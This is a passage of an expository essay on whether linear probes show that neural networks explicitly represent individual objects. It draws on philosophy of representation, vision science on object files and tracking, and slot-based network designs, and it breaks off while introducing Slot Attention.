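# Do linear probes show that neural networks represent individual objects explicitly?

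## What is a linear probe, and what is being asked about objects?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the internal numbers of a neural network. If a probe given only these numbers can detect that the network has processed a photograph of a dog, many researchers would conclude that the network represents the presence of a dog. Probes take little compute, work on almost any network, and are a standard tool for studying image and language models, but researchers disagree about what a successful probe shows. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue that the usual routine of training a probe and declaring a factor represented if accuracy is high is too permissive.

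Interpreting a probe's success is also difficult when the probe targets an individual object, such as a particular dog, rather than dogs in general or the colour brown. Success may mean that the network holds something that stands for that dog, or it may mean only that the network holds information from which an observer can work out facts about the dog, which is a weaker claim. Telling the two apart requires some understanding of what the network's internal numbers are.

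### Layers, input tokens and activation vectors

A neural network is a calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that runs in stages called layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation (commonly setting negative numbers to zero) and passes on a new list. Training adjusts the weights until the output of the last layer suits the task. The list that a layer computes for one input, or one part of an input, is called an activation vector. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

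Most of the networks in this dispute are transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models. A transformer first splits its input into units called input tokens. In text, these are words or pieces of words, and a table gives each one a starting vector. The vectors are 512 numbers long in the model from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced transformers. A token's starting vector does not depend on context. In an example from *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), "bank" has the same starting vector whether the text is about a river or a vault.

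Each layer brings in context through a step called attention. For every input token, it computes three vectors called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query of one token with the keys of the others, and the better the match, the more of the other token's value goes into the first token's new vector. A second step then transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector at "bank" can differ between a sentence about fishing and a sentence about loans. The number of vectors stays the same, so a sentence of nine input tokens has nine activation vectors at every layer.

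Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer to images. They cut each image into a grid of square patches and turned each patch into a vector by multiplying its pixel values by trained weights. At the start of the sequence they added the class token, an extra vector that corresponds to no patch. It starts out the same for every image, but attention adds information from the patches to it, and by the last layer it serves as a summary of the whole image.

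*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision transformer from Meta with 6.7 billion weights, 40 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. Its patches are 16 pixels wide, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels yields 1,024 of them. With one vector per patch per layer, the model produces about 168 million numbers for that picture. Nobody can make sense of that many numbers by reading them, which is much of the appeal of a probe.

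A probe's results depend on which vector it receives. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that, in a model with a class token, probes on individual patch vectors did very poorly at naming what the image showed, because the class token's vector had collected that information. Other models have no such summary vector. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues averaged the vectors of all patches so that they could use the same procedure for every model they tested. This average blends every object in the picture and the background into a single vector.

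### How researchers train a probe

The researchers freeze the network's weights and choose a layer. They run a set of examples through the network, each labeled by whether the property is present, and store each example's activation vector at that layer with its label. Then they fit the probe to these pairs and measure how often it is right on examples they held back from the fitting.

For a yes-or-no property the probe computes a score *s* from the entries *h*₁ to *h*ₙ of the activation vector:

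*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

The numbers *w* are the probe's own weights, one per entry, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means yes and a negative score means no. The usual fitting method, logistic regression, turns the score *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) and adjusts the weights to make the training labels as probable as possible. With more than two classes, the probe has a row of weights for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. In a regression probe, the weighted sum is itself the prediction, for example of an object's position.

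Suppose a toy network's activation vectors have two entries, and a probe is fitted on four pictures to tell pictures of something red from pictures of something blue. The fitted probe has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −2.

| Picture | Activation vector | Score 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 2 | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, red | (3, 3) | 1 | red |
| Training, red | (2, 0) | 2 | red |
| Training, blue | (2, 3) | −1 | blue |
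| Training, blue | (0, 1) | −3 | blue |
| Held out, red | (4, 2) | 4 | red |
| Held out, red | (1, 1) | −1 | blue (wrong) |
| Held out, blue | (1, 3) | −3 | blue |
| Held out, blue | (0, 2) | −4 | blue |

The probe gets all four training pictures right and three of the four new ones, so its held-out accuracy is 75%. The probe needs both entries, because in the training pictures a first entry of 2 occurs with both colours, and so does a second entry of 3. It is called linear because the points where its score is exactly zero form a straight line on paper, with red on one side and blue on the other, and a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions. If the blue points sat in a ring around the red ones, no linear probe could separate them, although a more flexible probe could. Because the result can depend on the kind of probe, we have to state the kind when we call a property decodable from an activation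 vector, which means that some probe of that kind can recover it.

A yes-or-no probe on DINOv3 has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while the network has billions. Part of the method's appeal is that a weighted sum seems too simple to compute much itself. A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the network it is applied. Odonnat and colleagues ran more than 144,000 probe evaluations on image and language models. In the image models, probing the best place gave accuracy up to ten percentage points higher than probing the output of the last layer, which is the usual choice.

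### From thermometer to evidence of representation

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to measure how suitable each layer's numbers were for classification. They likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. Their probes predicted the same classes that the network itself had learned to predict. In ResNet-50, an image network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, a probe on the raw input was wrong on 99% of held-out pictures. The error fell at almost every successive layer and reached 31% near the end. Alain and Bengio also used probes to find faults. In a 128-layer network they built with a shortcut around the first half, probes showed that no useful signal passed through the skipped half.

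They did remark that one could train probes on other labels to test whether information about a chosen factor is present at a given point. Researchers have since done this on a large scale, looking for the truth of a statement or the latitude of a city in networks that nobody trained to report them. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes probes that recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from the single vector at its final full stop.

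*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to tell black discs from white ones reached 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes trained to tell "my" discs from "yours" reached 99%. The network was the same in both cases, and only the labels differed. The hypothesis in the survey's title is that networks represent features as directions in the space of activation vectors. A feature, in the sense relevant to objects, is a property such as red, square or French, which several individuals can share. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

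A linear probe's accuracy has become evidence about what a network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field, takes the narrower view that high accuracy is a sign that the information is present in the network, and leaves open whether the network uses it.

### This mug, and mugs

Philosophers distinguish a kind from its members by counting. Liebesman notes in *Types and Tokens* that someone asked how many cars there are, given three Honda Civics, can correctly answer "three" or "one", depending on whether the question is about particular cars or models of car. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, make a similar distinction in perception, between recognising a mug and recognising *my coffee mug on the desk*.

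Most probing results about objects concern what kind of object a picture shows. A linear probe on DINOv3's summary vector correctly classifies 88.4% of test pictures into ImageNet's thousand categories, and a category such as "coffee mug" covers every coffee mug. Siméoni and colleagues tested separately, without a probe, whether the model could recognize individual objects. They took a photograph of a landmark and ranked other photographs by how similar their summary vectors were to that photograph's vector. DINOv3 scored 87.1 out of 100 for average precision on a set of Paris landmarks and 60.7 on an Oxford set.

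These scores show that the vectors contain more detail than what kind of object is shown. They don't show that anything in a vector stands for one particular building, because an unusual façade is enough to make two photographs of the same building alike. Three Civics of the same year and colour would be a harder test, because they are different cars with nearly all the same features.

People seem able to recognise what kind of thing they are seeing without registering it as a separate object. *Signal Detection Analyses of Repetition Blindness* (Kanwisher, Kim and Wickens, 1996) discusses experiments in which viewers see pictures in rapid succession and often miss a repeat. They report "bicycle, telephone, bicycle" less accurately than "bicycle, telephone, house". On Kanwisher's account, viewers recognise the second bicycle as a bicycle, but their visual system fails to register it as a new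 thing. Other psychologists attributed the effect to memory or guessing. The 1996 experiments found a real loss of sensitivity to repeated letters, which is evidence against guessing in particular. Kanwisher and colleagues call the internal record of one particular thing an object token.

The term "object token" is unfortunate because machine learning already uses "token" for the units into which a transformer divides its input, such as word pieces or image patches. An object token is an internal item that stands for one particular individual, as distinct from its kind or its features. Input tokens and object tokens rarely correspond one to one. A photograph is divided into patches regardless of its content, so a mug may cover thirty patches, and a patch at the mug's edge also contains some desk. In a text about the mug, the words "mug", "it" and "the chipped one" may all refer to the same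 object. Li and colleagues conclude that in a vision transformer any grouping into objects has to come from relations between patches, since no single patch contains it.

### Two scenes and two answers

Scene A contains a red square and a blue circle, and scene B contains a red circle and a blue square. Both scenes have the same four features, each occurring once, and differ only in how the features are paired. This pairing of features with the object that has them is called binding. Four flawless probes, one for the presence of each feature, would produce identical outputs for the two scenes. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) uses a similar example, with a red apple and a green pear, and traces the binding problem back to work by Frank Rosenblatt in 1961.

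A network that tells the scenes apart must therefore hold more than a list of the features present, and the dispute is over what else it holds. One view is that it holds a separate item for each object, so that in scene A one item would stand for the red square and another for the blue circle. Writers who say that a network represents objects "explicitly" often mean this, though the word has several meanings. Some designers build such items into the network. Slot Attention, as Li and colleagues describe it, gives a network a small set of slots and divides the parts of the image among them, aiming for one object per slot. Ordinary vision transformers have no slots, and some cognitive scientists have doubted that they can group features into objects at all. Li and colleagues think that these transformers can learn to do so through training.

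The other answer is that the network only carries information about objects. A form might record the ages of two sisters as a total of 30 and a difference of 4. Adding the two entries and halving the result gives the elder sister's age, 17, and this is the kind of weighted sum that a linear probe computes. The form still has no entry for the elder sister. This view is compatible with every accuracy figure in the literature. A probe that reads "red square" off scene A without error would show that the fact can be calculated simply from the network's numbers, but it would not show whether any part of those numbers stands for the square.

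## What makes information explicit?

Suppose a linear probe reads "cat" off an activation vector. Researchers who agree about every number in the network could still disagree about whether it represents the cat explicitly, because "explicit" has at least three established uses. In the classical school of cognitive science, information is explicit if it has its own item in the system, like a fact that someone has written down. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh proposed that information is explicit if the system can access it quickly. Neuroscientists often call information explicit if a linear decoder, their name for a linear probe, can read it from a pattern of activity.

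The eye's output is a good case for comparing these uses. When someone looks at a cat, the retina turns light into electrical signals, which the optic nerve carries to the brain. The person can tell by sight that it is a cat and not a dog, so the signals must contain enough information to distinguish the two. In *Use and usability*, a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) call object identity in the retina's output a classic example of useful information in an unusable format. "Object identity" here usually means the kind of object in view, whatever the angle or light, and not which particular cat it is.

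### An item with the right content

Under the structural standard, information is explicit only if a distinct item in the system has that information as its content. For the standard's best-known defenders, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, these items are symbols. According to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), they held that a distinct physical unit must encode the information through its syntax, the formal properties that the system's processes use to recognise and combine such units.

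A system can have a good deal of information without storing any item that has that information as its content. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, imagines a program that diagnoses faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. When the program is executing the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is OK, because it could not otherwise have reached that instruction. Yet its memory may contain nothing with the content "the power supply is OK". Programmers constantly rely on this sort of information.

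If a probe's input included the current position in Cummins's program, the probe could predict with perfect accuracy whether the power supply had passed its check. It would need only one weight and a constant, because the position alone determines the answer. Yet no item in the program's memory records that the power supply passed.

In another of Cummins's examples, the information lies partly outside the system. Directions to a house can consist only of left turns, right turns and a count of intersections. Given the town's streets, they carry information about where the house is, but nobody could work out the location without following the directions or tracing them on a map. A probe trained on many such sets of directions, all from the same starting point and each labelled with the correct address, might learn to name addresses accurately, because the labels would supply the street layout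 that the directions lack.

Daniel Dennett's 1982 essay *Styles of Mental Representation* divides representations into three kinds, which Spitzer (2016) explains with examples in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. An explicit representation is a meaningful physical object in a system, which the system can interpret and use. An implicit representation is one that the explicit representations logically imply. For example, a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears, even if the question has never come up.

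Dennett's remaining category, tacit representation, covers what designers or learning have built into the way a system works. When someone enters 2 + 2, a pocket calculator answers 4 because its circuits behave in a way that conforms to arithmetic, without looking up a rule that 2 + 2 = 4. Spitzer notes that if the calculator instead used a stored table of sums, the table's entries would be explicit representations.

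By the structural standard, the retina's output does not explicitly represent the cat. Each fibre of the optic nerve responds to light from a small part of the scene, and no fibre or group of fibres has the content "cat". Dennett's term "implicit" does not fit well either, because the signals are not statements that logically imply that a cat is present. The connections in later stages of the visual system embody tacit knowledge of what cats look like, much as the calculator's circuits embody arithmetic.

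Steiner defends a looser structural standard than Fodor's, one that better suits brains and neural networks. It requires a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying the information at that moment, but the structure need not be a symbol with its own syntax. It can spread over many neurons and share some of them with other structures. But on his account, if exactly the same set of active units carries two contents at once, and nothing else distinguishes the two, it represents neither explicitly. This matters for activation vectors because researchers routinely read several properties off all the entries of one vector. Whether each property could still have its own part of that vector is disputed.

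### Information that takes little work to retrieve

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, describes computation as making implicit information explicit. For example, "the cube root of 125" and "5" refer to the same number, but the first description is not explicitly about 5 because someone still has to calculate the root.

Kirsh also argued that our intuitions about explicitness come from written language and mislead us elsewhere. On Steiner's account, Kirsh picks out four properties of words on a page. They have a definite location, they keep their meaning when someone moves them, that meaning is determinate, and a reader of the language grasps it without further interpretation. Mental representations probably don't have all four. Even written language can have some of these properties without the others. One of Kirsh's later examples is the sentence "Police police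 police police police", which is grammatical and means that police who are policed by police themselves police police. All the words are visible, but most readers struggle to work out what the sentence means.

For Kirsh, explicitness is about "how quickly information can be accessed". The test in the 1990 paper is constant time, meaning that the time needed does not grow with the size of the structure being read. Reading the first name on a list takes as long for a million names as for ten, but finding a given name on an unsorted list takes longer as the list grows. In Steiner's summary of the full conditions, the system must be able to separate a symbol easily from its neighbours, identify it trivially and read it in constant time, and what the symbol explicitly encodes depends on the processes it sets off in constant time. So Kirsh apparently still required a distinct item and added quick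 access. The philosophers Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin, who took up the idea, dropped the distinct item and kept only ease and variety of use.

Hadley (1995), in *The "Explicit-Implicit" Distinction*, replied that Kirsh had failed to show that ordinary usage is seriously confused. Hadley also found the constant-time test far too strict, because almost no sentence of natural language would pass it. This objection has some force, since longer sentences generally take longer to understand and no fixed limit covers them all, yet most people would consider a written sentence a typical example of explicit information. Kirsh could accept this result, given the example about police, but "explicit" would then no longer mean what the classical theorists meant by it. Hadley offered definitions intended to preserve most intuitions about the clear cases.

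Steiner objects that explicitness should depend on what a system contains, not on how easily it can access information. If ease of access were the test, information that only one module of the mind could use would not be explicit, even if a definite item carried it. Knowledge spread through a network's connection weights would always be explicit, because the network can readily retrieve it, even when nothing in the network's current activity corresponds to it. This objection applies mainly to Clark and Clapin. Kirsh partly avoids it by requiring a distinct item.

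A linear probe passes the constant-time test because its weighted sum takes the same number of steps whatever the picture shows. But a whole network of fixed size passes too. An image model such as DINOv3 performs a fixed number of operations on a picture of a given size, so under a literal reading of the test, "cat" would be explicit in the raw pixels. It would also be explicit in the retina's output if the brain recognises cats in a fixed number of stages.

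Kirsh also described explicitness as a matter of degree, which avoids the problem. The less a given creature has to compute to extract information, the more explicit that information is for that creature. A fact that one weighted sum recovers is then near the explicit end of the scale, and the identity of an object in the retina's output is far from that end. *Explicitness with psychological ground* proposes a similar continuous scale but keeps a structural requirement. On any such scale, how explicit the information is depends on who extracts it. Someone who has memorised the powers of five sees at once that the cube root of 125 is 5, but someone else has to work it out.

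### What the next neuron could read

Neuroscientists sometimes call information "explicit" when downstream neurons could read it out directly (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018, *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*). This usage rests on a simple model of a neuron, in which it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as a linear probe does, and fires if the total is high enough. If a linear decoder can extract some information from a pattern of activity, then a neuron that receives enough of that pattern could extract it too. Kriegeskorte and Douglas credit this reasoning to a 2007 paper by James DiCarlo and David Cox. It also applies to artificial networks, whose layers consist largely of weighted sums.

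The retina shows why the choice of test pictures matters. Suppose an experimenter shows one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, many times each, and records the retina's response. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that a linear decoder could then tell new recordings apart, because the two photographs produce different patterns. This shows that the retina's output has information about which photograph was on display, but nothing about cats in general. Adding more photographs doesn't help if the experimenter tests the decoder on the photographs used to train it, because the decoder has a weight for every response channel, which is enough to fit many particular photographs.

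The proper test is to train the decoder on some cats and dogs and test it on others. Kriegeskorte and Douglas expect the decoder to fail on the retina, because the retina's responses to the two categories are "hopelessly entangled". Cats in different parts of the scene excite different fibres, while a cat and a dog in the same place excite many of the same ones, so no flat boundary separates the cats from the dogs. Decoding works better at later stages of the visual system, and Baker and colleagues cite the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys and other primates, where a linear decoder can recover what kind of object the animal is looking at.

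The standard depends on the assumption that a linear decoder resembles whatever reads the pattern in practice. Baker and colleagues point out that a linear decoder can be either weaker or stronger than a real neuron. Single neurons can perform some nonlinear operations, so a neuron may be able to extract information in one step that no linear decoder finds. Neurons also connect to only some of the cells in the previous stage, so a decoder with access to all of them may recover information that no neuron could. And the rest of the visual system can already decode the retina's activity. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which we could say represents its original contents only for someone who has the key.

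### From "explicit" to "represents"

Many papers leave out the word "explicit" and say only that a network represents something, but "represents" varies in meaning at least as much. Baker and colleagues sort these meanings into three levels: a state carries information, a system could use that information, and a system does use it.

At Level 1, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, provided that the connection isn't spurious. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the usual measure, called mutual information:

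*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

Here *H*(*X*) is the entropy of *X*, or how uncertain we are about it on average, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *Y*. If a picture is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, the uncertainty is one bit. If the retina's signals determine which animal it is, no uncertainty remains, so the signals carry one bit of information about the animal. They carry zero bits if they are unrelated to the animal.

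The retina's output therefore represents the cat at Level 1, but by the same criterion, a person's heart rate represents excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. Level 1 also makes it hard to explain what the rest of the visual system achieves. Processing a signal can preserve or lose information about the scene, but it can never add any. At Level 1, the later stages of vision therefore can't represent more about the scene than the retina's output does, just as the later layers of an image network can't represent more than the raw pixels.

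The later stages put the information into a better format, and format matters at Level 2. At this level, a state is a representation if its information is relevant to the system's goals and has a format that the system could use. The two conditions are independent. A rat's brain might contain easily decodable information about the texture of a maze's walls, which is of no use for finding the cheese but becomes useful if the rat decides to climb out. Baker and colleagues consider training a linear decoder a typical Level 2 method. It tests for particular information in a particular format, but they state that it cannot show whether the organism uses that information.

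Level 2 claims can concern individuals as well as kinds. Baker and colleagues give an example from brain scans of people looking at faces. A linear decoder can detect from activity in the fusiform face area whether a person is seeing a face, but it can't identify whose face it is. Identity is easier to decode from a region further forward in the brain, so by the readout standard, information about which person is in view is more explicit there. As with DINOv3 and the landmark photographs, the result leaves open whether anything in that region stands for the individual.

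At Level 3, a state is a representation only if it has the right kind of effect on what the system does. Baker and colleagues describe a viewer who watches a field of moving dots and judges their overall direction. Many neurons carry potentially useful information about the direction of single dots or clusters, but only the states that affect the judgement are representations at this level. Experimenters have altered activity in one motion-sensitive area of monkeys' brains and changed the animals' decisions, so researchers say that the area represents motion. For language models, the equivalent evidence would be that changing an activation vector changes the output as predicted.

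The retina's output carries information about the cat (Level 1), and the later visual system uses that information to recognise the cat (Level 3). But the information is not linearly decodable, so the retina fails the usual Level 2 test. This is consistent with Baker and colleagues, who say that the levels need not be nested. A failed linear probe is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use some information. Evidence of use is also limited, since researchers have known for decades which neurons a frog relies on to catch prey but still debate what exactly those neurons represent and in what format.

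### Must a representation be able to be wrong?

Philosophers usually also require that a representation can be mistaken. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of smoke, which carries information about fire but never misrepresents it. The philosopher Fred Dretske used "information" in a strict sense, in which a signal carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. A state that only carried information in this sense could not misrepresent anything. But people do make mistakes, such as taking a fox for a cat at dusk, and we expect a theory of representation to allow for them.

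At Level 1, a representation cannot be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. The wearer reaches to the wrong side of things, although the wearer's internal states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. Another of their examples is a face area that responds to an electrical outlet because the outlet looks a bit like a face. At Level 1, this response accurately represents "a face or an outlet". It counts as an error only if we assume that the area's function is to find people.

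The philosopher Jacqueline Harding built the possibility of error into a set of criteria for language models, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). The properties at issue are typically linguistic ones. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) mentions grammatical number, meaning whether a word is singular or plural. As Yetman quotes the criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property in a given task if it meets three conditions:

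- **Information:** the pattern bears information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to misrepresent the property for some input.

A linear probe's success on new examples meets the first condition but does not test the second. To show that the third is met, a researcher needs a case where the activations have the pattern for "plural" but the word is singular, and a reason to attribute the error to the network rather than the probe.

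Yetman rejects the third condition, misrepresentation. Yetman reads Harding as including it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman's counterexample is a map of Toronto. A driver who misaligns the compass on an accurate map will reliably get lost, so accuracy does not guarantee success. A driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that has the highways right and everything else wrong. How a representation affects behaviour depends on the procedure that uses it, so neither representation nor misrepresentation explains behaviour on its own, and Yetman sees no need to include misrepresentation among the criteria.

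The maps do show that accuracy and success don't always go together. But a map with wrong streets misrepresents, so the maps don't show that something can be a representation without being able to misrepresent. In a footnote, Yetman gives a better example of a representation that cannot misrepresent: knowledge is a representational state, and nobody can know something false. But "knowledge" may just be our name for a belief that is true and meets some further conditions, and beliefs can be false. The objection is more convincing as advice about testing, because a researcher can establish that a network carries and uses information about a property without first finding a case of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, which asks when a language model has beliefs, likewise treats the misrepresentation condition as redundant for its purposes.

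Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman instead proposes four conditions that together are enough for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in circumstances, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

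Yetman holds that a small linear probe gives evidence for the first two of these conditions. Yetman compares the network to an adult on a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, the adult surely can, and if a weighted sum can extract the information, so can the much more complex network. This argument is reasonable about what the network could learn to do but weaker about what it does now, because the trained weights in its later layers may ignore the combination of entries that the probe found. Testing the remaining two conditions requires interventions.

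### What is left when the words are settled

The table below lists the retina's output with four other cases, including the form from the previous section that records two sisters' ages as a total of 30 and a difference of 4.

| Information | Does it have its own item? | Does it take little work to retrieve? | Is it linearly decodable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" in the retina's output | no | no | no |
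| A given name on a long, unsorted list | yes | no | depends on how the list encodes names |
| "Power supply OK" in Cummins's program | no | yes, from the current instruction | yes, from the current instruction |
| The elder sister's age on the form | no | yes | yes |
| "Cat" in a vector on which a linear probe succeeds | open | yes | yes |

Information in the retina is classified the same way under each use of "explicit", which may be why the ambiguity so often goes unnoticed. The elder sister's age is not. Dennett would call it implicit because it follows logically from the two entries, while a neuroscientist could call it explicit because a weighted sum recovers it. Both would be right about what the form contains, and they would differ only in how they use the word.

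Much of the argument over probes is also about what "explicit" means. The readout standard requires only that information be linearly decodable, so the information meets it if a linear probe succeeds on suitable new examples. Anyone who uses "explicit" in this sense can correctly say that the network represents the cat explicitly. They go wrong only if they then conclude that the probe has found an item that stands for the cat.

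Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "explicit". People could still disagree about whether a network's later layers extract information from its vectors in anything like the way a linear probe does. They could also disagree about whether those layers use the information the probe finds, which is a causal question that an experimenter can investigate by changing the vector and seeing what happens.

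Whether an individual has a distinct item is also at least partly a question of fact, because it affects what can be changed independently. Raising the total on the form from 30 to 32 makes both sisters a year older, and no change to a single entry alters only the elder sister's age. If the form had a separate entry for each sister, changing one entry would be enough. Someone could reply that raising both the total and the difference by 1 also changes only the elder sister's age, from 17 to 18, so this combination of entries is effectively her item. Whether to accept that reply depends on what we require of something that stands for an individual.

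## What would count as a token for an individual object?

People can follow a particular object while its position and appearance change, so vision psychologists have had to work out what makes an internal item stand for one individual. Their experiments suggest criteria that we can also apply to neural networks, and even to a form that records the ages of two sisters.

### Letters in moving boxes

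In 1992 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system opens a temporary record, called an object file, for an object a person is looking at. The visual system keeps the same file for the object as it moves and adds what the person learns about it.

Their evidence came from experiments with letters in boxes. A viewer sees two boxes with a different letter in each. The letters vanish, the empty boxes move, and then one of the letters appears in one of the boxes for the viewer to name as fast as possible. Viewers name it faster if it returns in the box where they first saw it. *Mental Files in Psychology, Philosophy, and Linguistics* explains that the design rules out location as the cause. Familiarity can't be the cause either, because the viewer has just seen the letter whichever box it returns in. On the object-file account, the viewer stores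 the letter in the box's file during the first display, and the file stays with the box as it moves.

Other effects of attention move with objects too. People are slow to return their attention to something they attended to between about 0.3 and 1 second earlier. This delay follows the object when it moves, but later experiments suggested that some of the delay stays at the object's old location.

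### Ten identical plus signs

Zenon Pylyshyn argued that vision also needs something simpler than a file. A visual index points to a thing without describing it, much as "that" does in "that is red". A description such as "the red square on the left" picks out whatever fits it at the moment, so it fails when two things fit or when the square moves to the right. An index is supposed to stay on the same thing in both cases. Pylyshyn (2001) estimated in *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* that people have four or five of them.

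An index also cannot be wrong in the way a description can. Pylyshyn notes that we misperceive a thing only when we perceive it as something it is not, and an index doesn't present its object as anything. An index by itself would therefore fail Harding's condition that a representation must be able to misrepresent, although people's beliefs about the indexed thing can be false.

Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested the idea with a task that psychologists still use. Seven students watched a screen with ten identical plus signs. Between one and five of the signs flashed to mark them as targets, and then all ten moved at random for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. Occasionally a white square briefly replaced one of the signs, and the students had to press a key if that sign was a target. They missed 9.3%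 of the squares that replaced targets overall, and about 14% with five targets.

Once the flashing stops, a target looks exactly like the other signs, and only its history makes it a target. A student who reliably gives the right answer must have kept track of particular signs over time. One way to do this would be to attend to the targets one at a time and keep updating a list of their positions. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated how well this strategy could work and designed a second display on which it would be at most about 40% accurate, but people were 87% accurate on that display.

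How people do this remains in dispute. In the first experiment, the students became slower and less accurate as the number of targets grew, which doesn't fit a set of indexes that work independently and without loss of performance. *How many objects can you track?* (Alvarez and Franconeri, 2007) favours a limited resource that the targets share, and *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing* (Ayare and Srivastava, 2024) argues against indexes that operate before attention. Pylyshyn's own later paper, *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking*, reports that people who track the targets successfully are poor at recalling which target was which. They may have something closer to a single label, "target", on several objects than a distinct name for each.

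### Four tests

These disputes concern the brain's mechanism. The tasks themselves still show what an object token has to do, and we can state this as four tests:

- Duplicates: two exactly similar objects get two tokens.
- Persistence: an object keeps its token when its features change.
- Updating: the system can attach new information about an object to that object's token.
- Access: later processing can pick out the object through its token.

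A list of features fails the duplicates test, because "red" and "square" appear on it whether the scene has one red square or two. Adding a count of two would help, but nothing on the list would correspond to one square rather than the other. People can also recognise objects without individuating them. Pylyshyn describes groups of closely spaced lines seen out of the corner of the eye. Viewers can recognise the shape of the lines but cannot count them or pick out the third from the left.

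Persistence is hardest to account for when all of an object's visible features change at once. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey by Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, gives the extreme example of a fairy-tale prince who turns into a frog. Anyone following the story knows that the frog is the prince, even though nothing about their appearance connects them.

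Pylyshyn illustrates updating with a line drawing of a cube. A viewer may first register that the drawing has twelve lines and only later notice that one is longer than the rest. If the viewer's representation contains only the number of lines, it has no entry for the longer line, so the viewer has nothing to add the new fact to. The viewer could look for a line that already has a unique description and add the length to that description, but this works only if the earlier representation included such a description and the description is still true.

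The evidence for access comes from a search experiment by Pylyshyn and Jacquelyn Burkell. Viewers saw eleven X shapes, and a second later three to five more appeared. A tenth of a second after that, each X lost one stroke and changed colour, leaving tilted red and green lines. Viewers had to find a particular line, such as a green one leaning left, among those that had appeared late. The search time depended only on the mix of lines in this late group. Spreading the group further apart did not slow the search, which suggests that viewers could go straight to its members without scanning the space between. Pylyshyn compares this to a pointer in a computer, an address through which a program reaches a stored item directly.

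The probes described so far do not test any of this. A probe that detects "red square" in a summary vector, for example, would produce the same output whether there was one red square or two.

### What format do object tokens need?

Greff and colleagues approach the question as engineers who want neural networks to reason about objects. They want information about different objects to stay separate, so that the features of one don't interfere with those of another. The features of a single object should appear and disappear as a unit. The separation should also not depend on the objects' features, because otherwise a network could not handle combinations of features it has not encountered before.

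They also want every object's vector to have the same format. If one object's colour is in the third entry of its vector, every other object's colour should be in the third entry too, or at least along the same direction in the vector space. The network can then apply a relation such as "bigger than" to any pair of objects without learning it separately for each pair. Finally, they want a vector's features to vary independently and each object to have a stable identity over time, so that new information reaches the right representation.

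The simplest way to keep objects separate is to give each one its own vector, called a slot. Some designs reserve a slot for each category, but then a scene with two dogs has only one dog slot, and the design fails the duplicates test. Others assign a slot to each position in the image. Two dogs in different places then get different slots, but a dog that walks across the picture changes slots, which makes persistence difficult. In the most flexible type, which Greff and colleagues call "instance slots", any slot can hold any object, wherever it is and whatever it looks like. Because these slots are all alike, it is difficult to decide which object goes into which slot.

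### How Slot Attention works

Slot Attention is a network component that makes this decision through several rounds of calculation. Its input is a set of vectors, one per position in the picture, each including information about its position. In the original design, these vectors come from a convolutional network, an older kind of image network, while later versions often use a vision transformer's patch vectors. The output is a much smaller set of vectors called slots, which *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) compares to object files.

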